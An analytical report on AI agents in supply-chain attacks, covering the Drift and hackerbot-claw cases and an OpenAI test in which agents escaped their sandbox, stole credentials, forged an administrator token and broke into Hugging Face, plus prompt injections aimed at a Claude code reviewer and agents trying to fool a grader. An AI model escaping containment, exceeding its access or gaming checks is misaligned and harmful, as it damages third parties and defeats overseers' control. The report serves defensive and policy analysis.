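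Most human attackers wouldn't bother to look for a way into a company through its suppliers' suppliers. If every company has 50 suppliers, there are up to 2,500 companies two steps away from a given company and 125,000 three steps away. Nearly all the routes through them are useless to an attacker, and a person would have to research each one to find out. An agent can do that research for the price of the computing time, and can leave notes for the next agent about which routes are dead ends.

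Cheap exploration also puts smaller suppliers at risk. Once an attacker controls a supplier, stealing from each further customer costs little, so most of the expense is the first break-in. Suppose that break-in takes $20,000 of a person's time and each customer's data is worth $500. The attack is profitable only if the supplier has more than 40 customers. If an agent can do the same work for $2,000, attacking a supplier with five customers is profitable.

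### Fifty integrations at one per cent each

Suppose a company has 50 integrations, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of being the way in for an attacker. If the risks are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one fails:

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

A company could check all 50 of its suppliers, find each one acceptably safe, and still have a 39 per cent chance of trouble within the year.

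In practice the risks are correlated, because many services use the same packages, cloud hosts and login systems. In the most extreme case, all 50 integrations depend on one package and have no other weakness. The chance of any failure in a year is then only 1 per cent, but all 50 would fail together. The average is still half an integration per year, the same as if the risks were independent. Correlation therefore makes years with failures rarer but much worse, and a company that has had no failures for a decade can't conclude that its suppliers are safe.

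### Salesloft Drift, a theft run by people

In August 2025, thieves used one supplier to reach hundreds of companies, apparently without help from AI agents. The supplier, the software firm Salesloft, sells Drift, a chatbot for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. According to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other services during that time.

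From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Google analyst Austin Larsen said more than 700 organisations might be affected and that the attackers had "used a Python tool to automate the data theft process", according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Such a tool is an ordinary script that repeats the same steps for each victim.

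Krebs (2025) reported that Google found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. The thieves used valid tokens to get in through a connection that customers had approved, so a customer who examined only Salesforce's own security would have found no reason to worry.

Salesloft detected a problem and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. That was twelve days after the theft began and two days after the last theft for which Google gave a date. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products, but Krebs notes that it didn't tell them anyone had stolen the tokens. Customers learned about the stolen tokens from Google six days later.

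The thieves also used Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. A company that cancelled only its Salesforce connection could have left another one open.

### hackerbot-claw and the search for weak projects

Open-source projects accept proposed changes from strangers, and many run automatic checks on each proposal. If a project has set up these checks carelessly, they run the stranger's code with the project's own permissions. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began looking for such projects on GitHub. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection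 against this kind of attack.

The bot supposedly scanned 47,391 repositories, the folders where projects keep their code, according to SC Media. A person spending one minute on each would need about 20 working weeks. The bot then attacked at least seven, including projects run by Microsoft and the software company DataDog. It made six attempts on one very popular project over 18 hours, revising its approach each time. The first four failed and the last two worked, giving the bot a token that allowed it to change the project's code.

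The attacker did the most damage to Trivy, a widely used program that scans other software for flaws. The attacker stole a credential, hid the real repository, deleted years of releases and published a tampered extension for a code editor.

Some defences worked. DataDog's staff fixed the weakness in their project within nine hours. Another project used Claude to review proposed changes, and hackerbot-claw twice planted instructions telling Claude to alter the project and approve the proposal. Claude recognised both attempts and refused. The project also hadn't given Claude the tools to change files, so even if it had been misled, it could have done little more than post a false comment.

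Investigators disagree about how much the bot achieved and how much it did by itself. Sharma's article gives both four and six as the number of projects where the bot ran its own code, while Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirmed three. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory to open-source developers, called the campaign autonomous, but Cohen wrote "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The profile is weak evidence of autonomy, since anyone can write one. The revised attempts are better evidence, but a person could also revise a failed attack five times in 18 hours.

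There are also signs that a person was involved. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a second account that had tried the same technique on a test project a month earlier. A Trivy maintainer believes that both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. The second account also attacked Trivy about five hours before the main campaign began, and BoostSecurity thinks it most likely captured Trivy's credential then. Sharma instead traces the theft to hackerbot-claw's own attack the following day, 19 minutes before the attacker first used the credential. If BoostSecurity is right, the most damaging theft of the campaign happened before the bot had started. The case is therefore much better evidence of low-effort searching than of an agent carrying out a major attack alone.

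The search didn't require AI either. BoostSecurity's scanner, an ordinary program that looks for known mistakes, had found Trivy's weakness on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. The attack was possible only because nobody had fixed it. Pillar Security's *Hackerbot-Claw* warns that thousands of repositories still have the same weaknesses.

### TeamPCP and the six-hour campaign

TeamPCP did much more damage than hackerbot-claw, mostly with a worm called Shai-Hulud. Since late 2025 the group has put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools. When developers install one of these tools, the code steals their credentials, which TeamPCP uses to tamper with the tools those developers make. Shai-Hulud repeats this process by itself. It spreads wherever the stolen credentials give it access, so nobody has to plan a long route through several firms.

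Estimates of the damage depend on what people count. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations, fewer than CloudSEK counted for LiteLLM alone. The counts may differ because TeamPCP collected keys from some organisations without breaking into them further. *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports more than 500,000 stolen credentials.

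The worm is scripted malware, and the group behind it, TeamPCP, is made up of people. Larsen described the group to Krebs as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors". In May 2026 TeamPCP offered a 1,000-dollar prize for the largest supply-chain attack using the worm's published code. It said it was using the contest to recruit and would buy useful access from entrants. Since the group is still recruiting skilled people, it evidently hasn't replaced them with agents.

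TeamPCP attacks other people's AI tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers both TeamPCP and attackers who use AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), TeamPCP puts malicious code into repositories that AI coding assistants copy. Some malware samples also contained requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the attackers probably hoped that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and so miss the malicious code.

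SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* also attributes to TeamPCP a campaign in which AI agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* instead attribute the campaign to an unnamed attacker who wanted money, and discuss TeamPCP separately. These two accounts are probably right, because Google has its own label for TeamPCP and would presumably have used it if TeamPCP were responsible. That leaves no good evidence that TeamPCP has used an AI agent to run an attack.

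An unnamed attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for targets, collected credentials, corrected their own errors and switched between network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. Anyone who trusted traffic because of where it came from was relying on that organisation's security, which they had no way to check.

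A human set the goal of this campaign, and AI carried it out. Even so, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks against real targets, presumably because a person had prepared so much of this one.

### Third parties in the July 2026 attack

OpenAI's agents made heavy use of people unconnected to the company's test, including Hugging Face users whose exposed credentials let the agents upload files there. In an unrelated run in May, according to OpenAI, agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used one to set up a relay for web traffic.

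From 9 to 13 July, the agents also stored stolen credentials, attack code and replies from other services in an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had found the account holder's credential in public. Their activity may have looked to the platform's operator like a customer saving files. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected anything on the platform beyond that account.

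The agents used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as their base. It was open to the Internet and required no login. The agents took full control of the container, the sealed-off space in which the application ran, and sent requests to Hugging Face and other services from there. They didn't escape into Modal's platform, and Modal confirmed that its isolation had held. The isolation protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face, which was attacked from the servers of a respectable cloud provider.

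The agents got into Hugging Face's production servers through a dataset they had uploaded, which the servers processed automatically, as they do for any user. Inside OpenAI, an agent replaced the package server's copy of a trusted piece of software with its own version so that a later test machine would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. At Hugging Face, agents changed a private code repository and triggered its automatic checks, but the change never reached a release. With slightly different timing, agents could have tampered with software that other people then installed.

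The account holders and Modal's customer had little that was useful to the agents in itself. A small company that thinks its data isn't worth stealing may still have an account or server that an attacker could use against someone else.

### Whether agents were needed

People were carrying out large supply-chain attacks long before AI agents could help. In 2020, attackers tampered with software from SolarWinds, an attack that BoostSecurity's *SLSA dip* describes as central to that year's breach of the US federal government. In other attacks, people used a script to steal from Drift's customers and a worm to collect half a million credentials. Google's researchers described the move towards agents as incremental, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

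Agents add little to the scale of a supply-chain attack. Once an attacker holds a supplier's tokens or has altered a popular tool, the same few steps work against every customer, and a script can repeat them as well as an agent can. Agents are more useful before and after that stage, when the attacker has to find a weak supplier, get past an unexpected obstacle, or work out which of 700 victims has something worth taking.

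No public case yet shows an agent planning a route through three or four companies to reach a victim it had chosen at the start. The July attack comes closest. The agents combined a stranger's storage account, another stranger's application and Hugging Face's own dataset service, but they found these as they went along. The danger from long routes is still a prediction, based on exploration becoming easier. Companies have no reason to wait for such an attack before defending against it, because the human-run attacks have already reached thousands of organisations and most of the same defences work against both.

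### Fewer integrations and narrower tokens

Removing integrations reduces the risk. In the example with independent failures, going from 50 integrations to 20 lowers the yearly chance of at least one failure from 39 to 18 per cent. Integrations that nobody uses any more are the easiest to remove, and they still pose a risk because their tokens often still work. After that, each removal takes away something useful to the company. Replacing a supplier's product with home-made software can increase the risk, since a firm of sixty people is unlikely to write a safer payment system than a specialist.

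A company should count shared causes of failure as well as suppliers. If five of the wholesaler's services depend on the same login provider, replacing one with another that uses the same provider changes the risk very little.

The company can limit each remaining integration's token to the permissions it needs, a practice called least privilege. A chatbot on the wholesaler's website has to add new enquiries to the customer database, but it probably doesn't need to read ten years of old ones. A thief with the narrower token could add false enquiries, which would be a nuisance but not a data breach. BoostSecurity similarly advises open-source projects to keep powerful tokens out of any automatic check that a stranger can trigger.

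A backup service still has to read everything, and some suppliers offer only one level of access, with no room for a small customer to negotiate. Some companies accept a supplier's token only from that supplier's usual network addresses, which would stop a thief from using it elsewhere. That check fails if the attacker works from inside the supplier's systems, as the agents in the six-hour campaign worked from inside their victim's.

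### Waiting before installing a new version

Many tampered packages are available only briefly before somebody notices. Robert reports in *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* that the tampered Trivy extension was available for about 34 hours. A company that waited three days before installing any new version would have avoided it, with almost no downside.

But the same wait would leave known flaws unpatched for three more days, and attackers were already trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out. The sensible rule is to delay ordinary updates and install urgent security fixes immediately. An attacker who knows the rule will describe a tampered update as an urgent fix, so someone has to confirm the fix through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a warning from a national security agency.

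Tampering can still be discovered if everyone waits before installing new packages, because security companies examine the packages without relying on them. BoostSecurity's tools detected hackerbot-claw's code while the attacker was still preparing it. A delay fails against tampering subtle enough to escape these examinations for weeks, and capable agents may become good at writing such code.

### Checking where software came from

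A provenance check verifies a signed record of where a package came from, including which project's code went into it and which system built it. The check is good at catching impostors, because someone who publishes a fake package under a similar name can't produce a valid record from the real project.

Provenance checks failed in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a set of popular programming tools. An attack related to TeamPCP's worm, at least by name, then spread to more than 170 packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project that maintains a widely used provenance standard, explains that the attackers got their code to run inside TanStack's own build system and stole the identity it used for signing. The provenance records were therefore valid and correctly named the project and the system that had built the files, so a customer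 who checked both would have found nothing wrong.

These packages had Level 2 protection under the SLSA standard, which means that a hosted service built the software and signed the record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't interfere with another or reach the signing key. The SLSA project says that a system that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its explanation fits the attack, which depended on both of the weaknesses that Level 3 rules out.

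Even Level 3 doesn't rule out malicious code. If a project's maintainers accept a malicious change, a perfectly isolated system will still build it and sign an accurate record of the build. A customer can reduce this risk by asking for evidence that a second person reviewed each change. An independent organisation can also build the same code on its own machines and compare the results, which would reveal tampering during the original build. Few companies can do this for every package they use, so most will have to rely on a trusted organisation to do it.

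A simpler clue was that both builds that published the malicious files failed, because a test caught a problem after the attackers had stolen the signing identity. An alert for packages published by a failed build would have revealed the attack within minutes.

### Revoking access across several firms

A token that connects two companies can endanger both, and a third company often issued it. In the Drift case, Google revoked the affected tokens for its own services and switched off its connection to Drift, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked their tokens. Wiz advised customers to also replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift. Each firm could see only part of the theft, so a customer who acted on only one firm's warning might have missed the rest.

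The July attack had the same problem. The storage account had turned up in both companies' investigations and was one of the clues that finally linked them. If the companies had been able to compare such clues when Hugging Face locked the agents out, OpenAI might have stopped its tests almost a week earlier.

Firms can prepare for this by agreeing beforehand whom to contact, what evidence to send and who may cancel a token without waiting for the other side. Firms also need to automate the replacement of stolen credentials. At one minute each, replacing the 500,000 credentials that TeamPCP stole would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and an agent with the list can try them all long before then.

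A mistaken shared warning about a popular service could disconnect hundreds of customers at once, and an attacker might send a false warning to cause this. Suspending a token for an hour while somebody checks the warning is safer than cancelling it permanently, and does nearly as much to stop a theft in progress.

An attacker who has the key that signs tokens can make new ones after the old ones are cancelled, so the system's owner has to replace the key too. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing material that the earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to make a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. Replacing the key cancels the genuine tokens along with the forged ones, so every customer has to reconnect.

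Companies often don't know who can cancel a credential until they need to cancel it. Robert reports that a former employee of Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, revoked the token used to publish the tampered extension. The former employee evidently still controlled a token that could publish software in the company's name. For each integration, the wholesaler should record who can cut it off and include that person in revocation drills.

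## Motive, deterrence and attribution

Patches and narrow permissions limit what attackers can do, whoever they are. Many threat models also depend on assumptions about what attackers want and fear. A furniture wholesaler, for example, might reason that spies have no interest in a furniture business, that thieves want card numbers, and that its own staff won't steal because they would be identified from the logs.

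Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to suffer for it. Attribution means working out who was behind an attack, which is necessary before anyone can punish the attacker. Investigators may trace the attack only to a machine, or they may identify a person and the government that person works for.

Staff logs and criminal charges against foreign hackers both rely on deterrence. Responders use attribution to predict what an intruder will do next. If they recognise a gang, they look for backdoors where that gang usually leaves them. A ransomware victim may pay because the same gang gave other victims their files back. Encryption relies on neither deterrence nor attribution, so it works as well against an attacker that has no name or motive.

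### Why punishment doesn't deter an agent

The argument that agents escape deterrence has three steps:

1. Punishment deters only those who can foresee it and fear it.
2. An AI agent does neither.
3. Restraint therefore has to come from whoever runs the agent.

The first step is nearly true by definition, although punishment can also stop attacks without deterring anyone. A hacker in prison can't launch more attacks, even if the prospect of prison never worried him.

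An agent can foresee a penalty and plan around it. OpenAI's agents expected a grader to reject dishonest answers and spent days looking for a way to fool it. But that penalty affected the agents' task. A fine or a prison sentence would fall on a company or a person, since an agent has no money or liberty to lose. Shutting down one agent also doesn't discourage the next, unless somebody retrains the model or changes its instructions.

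The conclusion leaves out the developer, who can train the model to refuse. A few of the July agents refused to join the attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that such training has proved inadequate against people who keep trying to get round it, and conclude that organisations using agents need their own controls. The threat of punishment can push operators to add these controls, but only if the operators can foresee and prevent an attack and have something to fear.

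### Criminals who use agents

A criminal who sends an agent to rob a company easily meets the first two conditions. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), its advice to companies, the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat the agent as a tool and to look for criminal intent in the person who gave the order. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

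Agents may still weaken deterrence by letting a criminal finish many attacks before the police finish one investigation. Suppose a thief makes $1,000 from each attack, would give up $200,000 to stay out of prison, and runs a 1 per cent risk of arrest each time. A single attack isn't worth it, because the expected penalty is $2,000. A thief who works by hand faces the same odds with each attack, and an arrest stops him from carrying out more. With agents, he might complete 500 attacks within weeks. He would then almost certainly go to prison, an expected penalty of about $199,000, but he would have made $500,000. He breaks even at about 160 attacks. This assumes that he can cash out that many times and that the police don't recover the money. Seizing the proceeds therefore becomes more important as attacks get faster.

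Police can also investigate the people and services behind an agent. A person still picks the targets, collects the money and pays for the computing. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that attackers depend on AI models, cloud computing, hosting and payment services, and that authorities could cut off their access to any of these. An agent can also expose its owner by mistake, as the one Unit 42 studied did when it published its owner's keys and target lists. Australian police have arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, whose worm spread without anyone steering it.

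Some of these traces are disappearing. A thief who runs an open-weight model on stolen computing has no account with an AI company and no bill to pay. Attackers who want money still have to collect it, and that payment is harder to hide. The threat of arrest therefore still has some deterrent effect on profit-seeking criminals in places where the police cooperate. The lack of such cooperation elsewhere was already the main limit on deterrence before criminals had agents.

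### States that deny responsibility

AI agents give governments a better excuse for an attack than denying it. An official can admit that the attack came from the country's own systems but call it a test that went wrong. Hardly anyone would have believed that before July 2026, but since then OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed attacks by their own models, according to Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Schneier thought that if the model that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis.

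OpenAI supported its explanation by letting outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. An intelligence service is unlikely to do the same, so the victim would have to judge the excuse from the attack itself. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, even if an agent picks a target by itself or goes further than planned. But proving that a state deployed the agent is difficult, particularly if the state worked through a contractor.

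Investigators often attribute attacks by recognising habits, and agents make habits less informative. The group behind GTG-1002 mostly worked from nine to six, which gives a clue to its time zone. Investigators would lose that clue if the group's agents didn't have to wait for human approval. Two unrelated groups that use the same model may also write similar code, and an agent can add comments in any language its owner chooses. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to such false signals, though they think existing methods can still work.

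Attribution is also harder when a few people run many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by only about 17,000 people. An investigator who identifies an agent there still has to find out which person runs it.

A government could respond to a state's failure to stop an attack, whatever the state intended. This would give states a reason to contain their agents, but it could also turn a real accident into a conflict.

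### Guessing the motive from the behaviour

Hugging Face reported the break-in to local police before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's test agents, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). There turned out to be no criminal in the usual sense of someone who wanted the break-in. Calling the police was still the right decision, because the stolen credentials alone justified it.

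Guessing an attacker's motive is dangerous when responders use the guess to decide what to protect next. A team that believes it is facing a thief will probably guard customer records and payment details first, but these agents left almost all such data alone. A responder might have concluded from that restraint that the attacker was a careful spy and started looking for a foreign government.

A ransom note can mislead a victim by suggesting that the attacker wants money and will therefore keep the data recoverable. JadePuffer's agent left such a note after losing the only key, so paying would not have recovered the data. A victim who is considering payment should first make the attacker restore some files, although this doesn't prove that the rest can be recovered.

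The lack of an obvious motive is a poor reason to leave a system out of a threat model. A wholesaler may be right that no spy or thief wants its old test server, but a stranger's agent might need somewhere to store files. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Few gyms would have considered that motive in a threat model. For unintended attacks, it is more useful to ask what the company has that could help an agent with someone else's task.

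### Whether an unintended attack is a crime

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Johnson explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a charge under the present law for attacks like the one in July. Kiran Raj, another former department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks.

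The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But an employee who breaks into a company knows what he is doing and can go to prison for it, and prosecutors have no such defendant when an agent breaks in. Ohm's comparison works better as a criticism of the law, under which a company may face less criminal risk when its software breaks in than when its staff do.

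In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a possible way round the problem of intent. They argue that switching off a capable model's safeguards while it has a route to the Internet could count as reckless, and one clause of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage. But that clause first requires intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness applies only to the damage that follows. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI, and not just its agents, intended the access.

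Their precedents have the same weakness, because both defendants meant their code to reach other people's machines, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox. An appeal court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991 even though his worm spread without his direction, but he had written it to enter other people's computers, so the case may not answer Schneier's question about why nobody has charged OpenAI. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim go forward against Porsche over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

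Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each incident. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could claim not to have known what its agents might do. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). Alston & Bird add that courts can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. Even so, a company can know that its agents sometimes attack someone without knowing that they are attacking Hugging Face. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had seen agents get into OpenAI's own network, which is good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of a crime against another company.

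Prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026, according to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026). The FBI's director has suggested that the bureau will focus on people who build models to commit crimes. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar gap because its basic offence also requires intent to gain unauthorised access. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

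### Who pays for the damage

A company can be responsible for harm without being guilty of a crime. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the operator to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. On this view the operator is plainly responsible. A California law supports this view. It generally bars defendants from escaping civil liability just because an AI system acted autonomously.

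There is less agreement about how careful the operator has to be. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the operator didn't take reasonable precautions, so a court would examine decisions such as the one on 27 June. Under strict liability, the operator pays however careful it was. That simplifies the victim's case and gives companies a reason to avoid dangerous tests, including useful ones. Ramakrishnan defends the negligence rule, with qualifications, for developers of general-purpose models. An article in Lawfare argues that lawsuits are a limited way to govern such companies and that regulation would be better, but that lawsuits could help until regulation arrives.

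OpenAI already faces at least two suits. A public interest law group sued in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking a court order, the return of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. Neither of California's claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Other companies' accidents suggest that a judgment against one company won't solve the problem, though they don't make OpenAI's precautions adequate.

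Victims can also improve their legal position. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped in customers' accounts, the court gave weight to Amazon's express demand that Perplexity stop. The court's order is on hold during an appeal. A company that finds a stranger's agent on its systems and can identify the operator should still refuse permission in writing, because the operator can't easily claim ignorance afterwards.

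### The European Union's gaps

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the AI Act, data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws a provider of AI agents may have to follow at the same time. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the problem is that lawmakers wrote such rules for human operators and predictable software. Their paper came out on 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted its tests.

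They argue that the EU focuses too much on the companies that develop models and too little on the organisations that use them. If the wholesaler's office agent broke into a supplier's database, the model's developer would probably not know which passwords the wholesaler had given it. Certification has a related weakness, since an agent that passes a test before sale may behave differently once it has new tools or reads a hostile email. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for defence or national security, which are likely to include a state's attacking agents.

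Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations that use agents to limit what the agents can do, log their actions, report serious failures and be able to suspend them. These duties would not help against criminals who ignore them, but they would otherwise help with attribution as well as prevention, because a log shows whose agent acted and what its owner asked it to do.

### Whether victims ever find out

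Nobody can sue over an attack they don't know about. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three hadn't noticed before Anthropic reviewed its records.

US law did not require OpenAI to disclose the July attack, according to Booth. California and New York require large AI companies to report serious safety incidents, but only those that could kill or badly injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said an earlier version would have covered the attack. Since September 2026, manufacturers in the EU have had to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are exploiting, but Forkast points out that no matching duty covers what an agent does. If the July attack happened there now, the maker of the package server's software might have to report its flaws,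 while the agents' operator could stay silent about what the agents did.

Voluntary disclosure has worked better than one might expect, but the lawsuits could discourage it. Ohm built his case from published reports, many of them OpenAI's own, and California now accuses OpenAI of giving investigators mostly public information and redacted documents. If a company discovers that its own agents broke into a system and the victim hasn't noticed, it must choose between warning the victim and keeping the evidence from a future opponent in court. A legal duty to warn the victim would remove that choice.

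## Defences that do not depend on a slow attacker

Some of a company's defences only make an attack slow, tedious or expensive. Others make a particular step impossible, or limit the damage once an attacker has taken it. AI agents mainly weaken the defences that rely on attacks taking effort, so a company needs to know which of its defences those are.

### Telling effort from impossibility

One way to sort defences is to ask whether they would stop an attacker that never gives up. Suppose an account has a four-digit PIN and the system accepts ten guesses an hour. Most people would give up within a day, but an agent can try all 10,000 PINs in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the account has a random password of twelve letters and digits instead, trying every combination would take more than ten thousand trillion years. The limit on guesses therefore only adds effort unless there are too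 many combinations to try at that rate.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the administrators' login page at an unusual address | Has to find the page | Adds effort |
| Making a program's code hard to read | Needs longer to understand it | Adds effort |
| A login device that answers only the genuine website | Learns nothing reusable from a fake login page | Makes a step impossible |
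| Deleting customer records that nobody needs | Can't steal them | Makes a step impossible |
| A backup that no account on the network can change | Can destroy the originals but not the copy | Limits damage |
| A daily cap on outgoing payments | Can steal one day's limit before somebody notices | Limits damage |

Making an attacker work harder still has some value. Computing costs money, so a defence that doubles an agent's work roughly doubles what a victim must be worth for the attack to be profitable. It also gives defenders more time to notice the attack. But both benefits shrink as models get cheaper and faster, and nobody can say how long a hidden login page will delay an agent next year. The value of a backup the agent can't reach doesn't depend on the agent's speed. JadePuffer's victim couldn't have recovered its encrypted records by paying, because the agent had lost the key, but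 a recent backup out of the agent's reach would have restored them.

### Hard cases

A patch fixes one flaw and leaves the rest. It stops an attacker who knows only that flaw, but one who can find another just has to do more work. OpenAI's agents returned to the package server soon after responders repaired the first flaw.

It is also unclear whether the standard protections on ordinary software depend on a slow attacker. When ExploitGym switched them on, Claude Mythos Preview's successful exploits fell from 157 to 45. The protections prevented the other 112 within the time allowed, but the scores don't show how many of those were impossible and how many only needed more time.

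An intruder cannot move between two networks if nothing connects them. But most barriers between networks let staff through, and an intruder then only has to find a way to use that access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the July agents got into Hugging Face's VPN, a private connection to its internal systems, and bypassed the network restrictions on its code repositories.

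The same report describes how one agent took over a production server and obtained its temporary credentials. These let the agent read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. This limit made the stolen credentials less useful, but it didn't protect Hugging Face, because other agents got much further by other routes.

Sandboxes are the hardest case. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct connections to the Internet, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package server. A barrier designed to be impossible to cross may only be difficult to cross, because the software that implements it can have flaws. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be considered fully robust.

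### Why layers have to fail separately

Any barrier may have an undiscovered flaw, so a company needs several. OpenAI recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. Most of the benefit depends on the controls being independent.

Suppose an attack has to get past three controls, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

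$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. Now suppose that half of each control's failures come from a cause they all share, such as a stolen administrator account that can switch off all three. That cause arises one time in 20, and it defeats every control at once. The chance that all three fail for separate reasons is tiny by comparison, so the total stays at about one in 20. Each control is exactly as reliable as before, but together they are fifty times worse.

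| Controls in the attacker's way | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three controls with the shared cause | About 1 in 20 |
| Four controls with the shared cause | About 1 in 20 |
| Two controls with the shared cause and one independent control | About 1 in 190 |

Replacing one of the three controls with one that doesn't share their weakness makes the company nearly ten times safer, while adding a fourth control with the same weakness achieves almost nothing.

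Controls often share a login service, a supplier or a cloud account, so one break-in can defeat several of them. If one program manages the rules for every barrier, an attacker only has to compromise that program. The controls may also send all their alerts to one person, who may be asleep. At OpenAI, a break-in at the package server defeated the rules against outside access and against working together. OpenAI now isolates risky work at two levels, around each sandbox and around the whole group of machines. It has also added controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

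### The same AI model on every layer

A company might use separate copies of one AI model to write its software, review the code and watch for attacks. These three layers of defence may not be independent, because the model may tend to overlook the same mistakes it tends to make.

Ghanem adapts a formula from older research on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the builder puts a flaw into a given program, and *t* the chance that the tester then misses it. Averaged over all programs, the chance that a flaw gets through is

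$$P = \bar{b} \times \bar{t} + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

where the bars mark averages. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the builder and the tester tend to do badly on the same programs.

In an invented example, 90 per cent of programs are easy, and the builder and tester each fail on 5 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, and each fails on 55 per cent of those. A flaw gets through in 3.25 of every 100 programs, compared with the 1 in 100 expected from multiplying their average failure rates of 10 per cent. The 3.25 figure assumes that attackers pick programs at random, but an attacker with many agents can search for the hard ones, where about 30 in 100 have a flaw that the tester missed.

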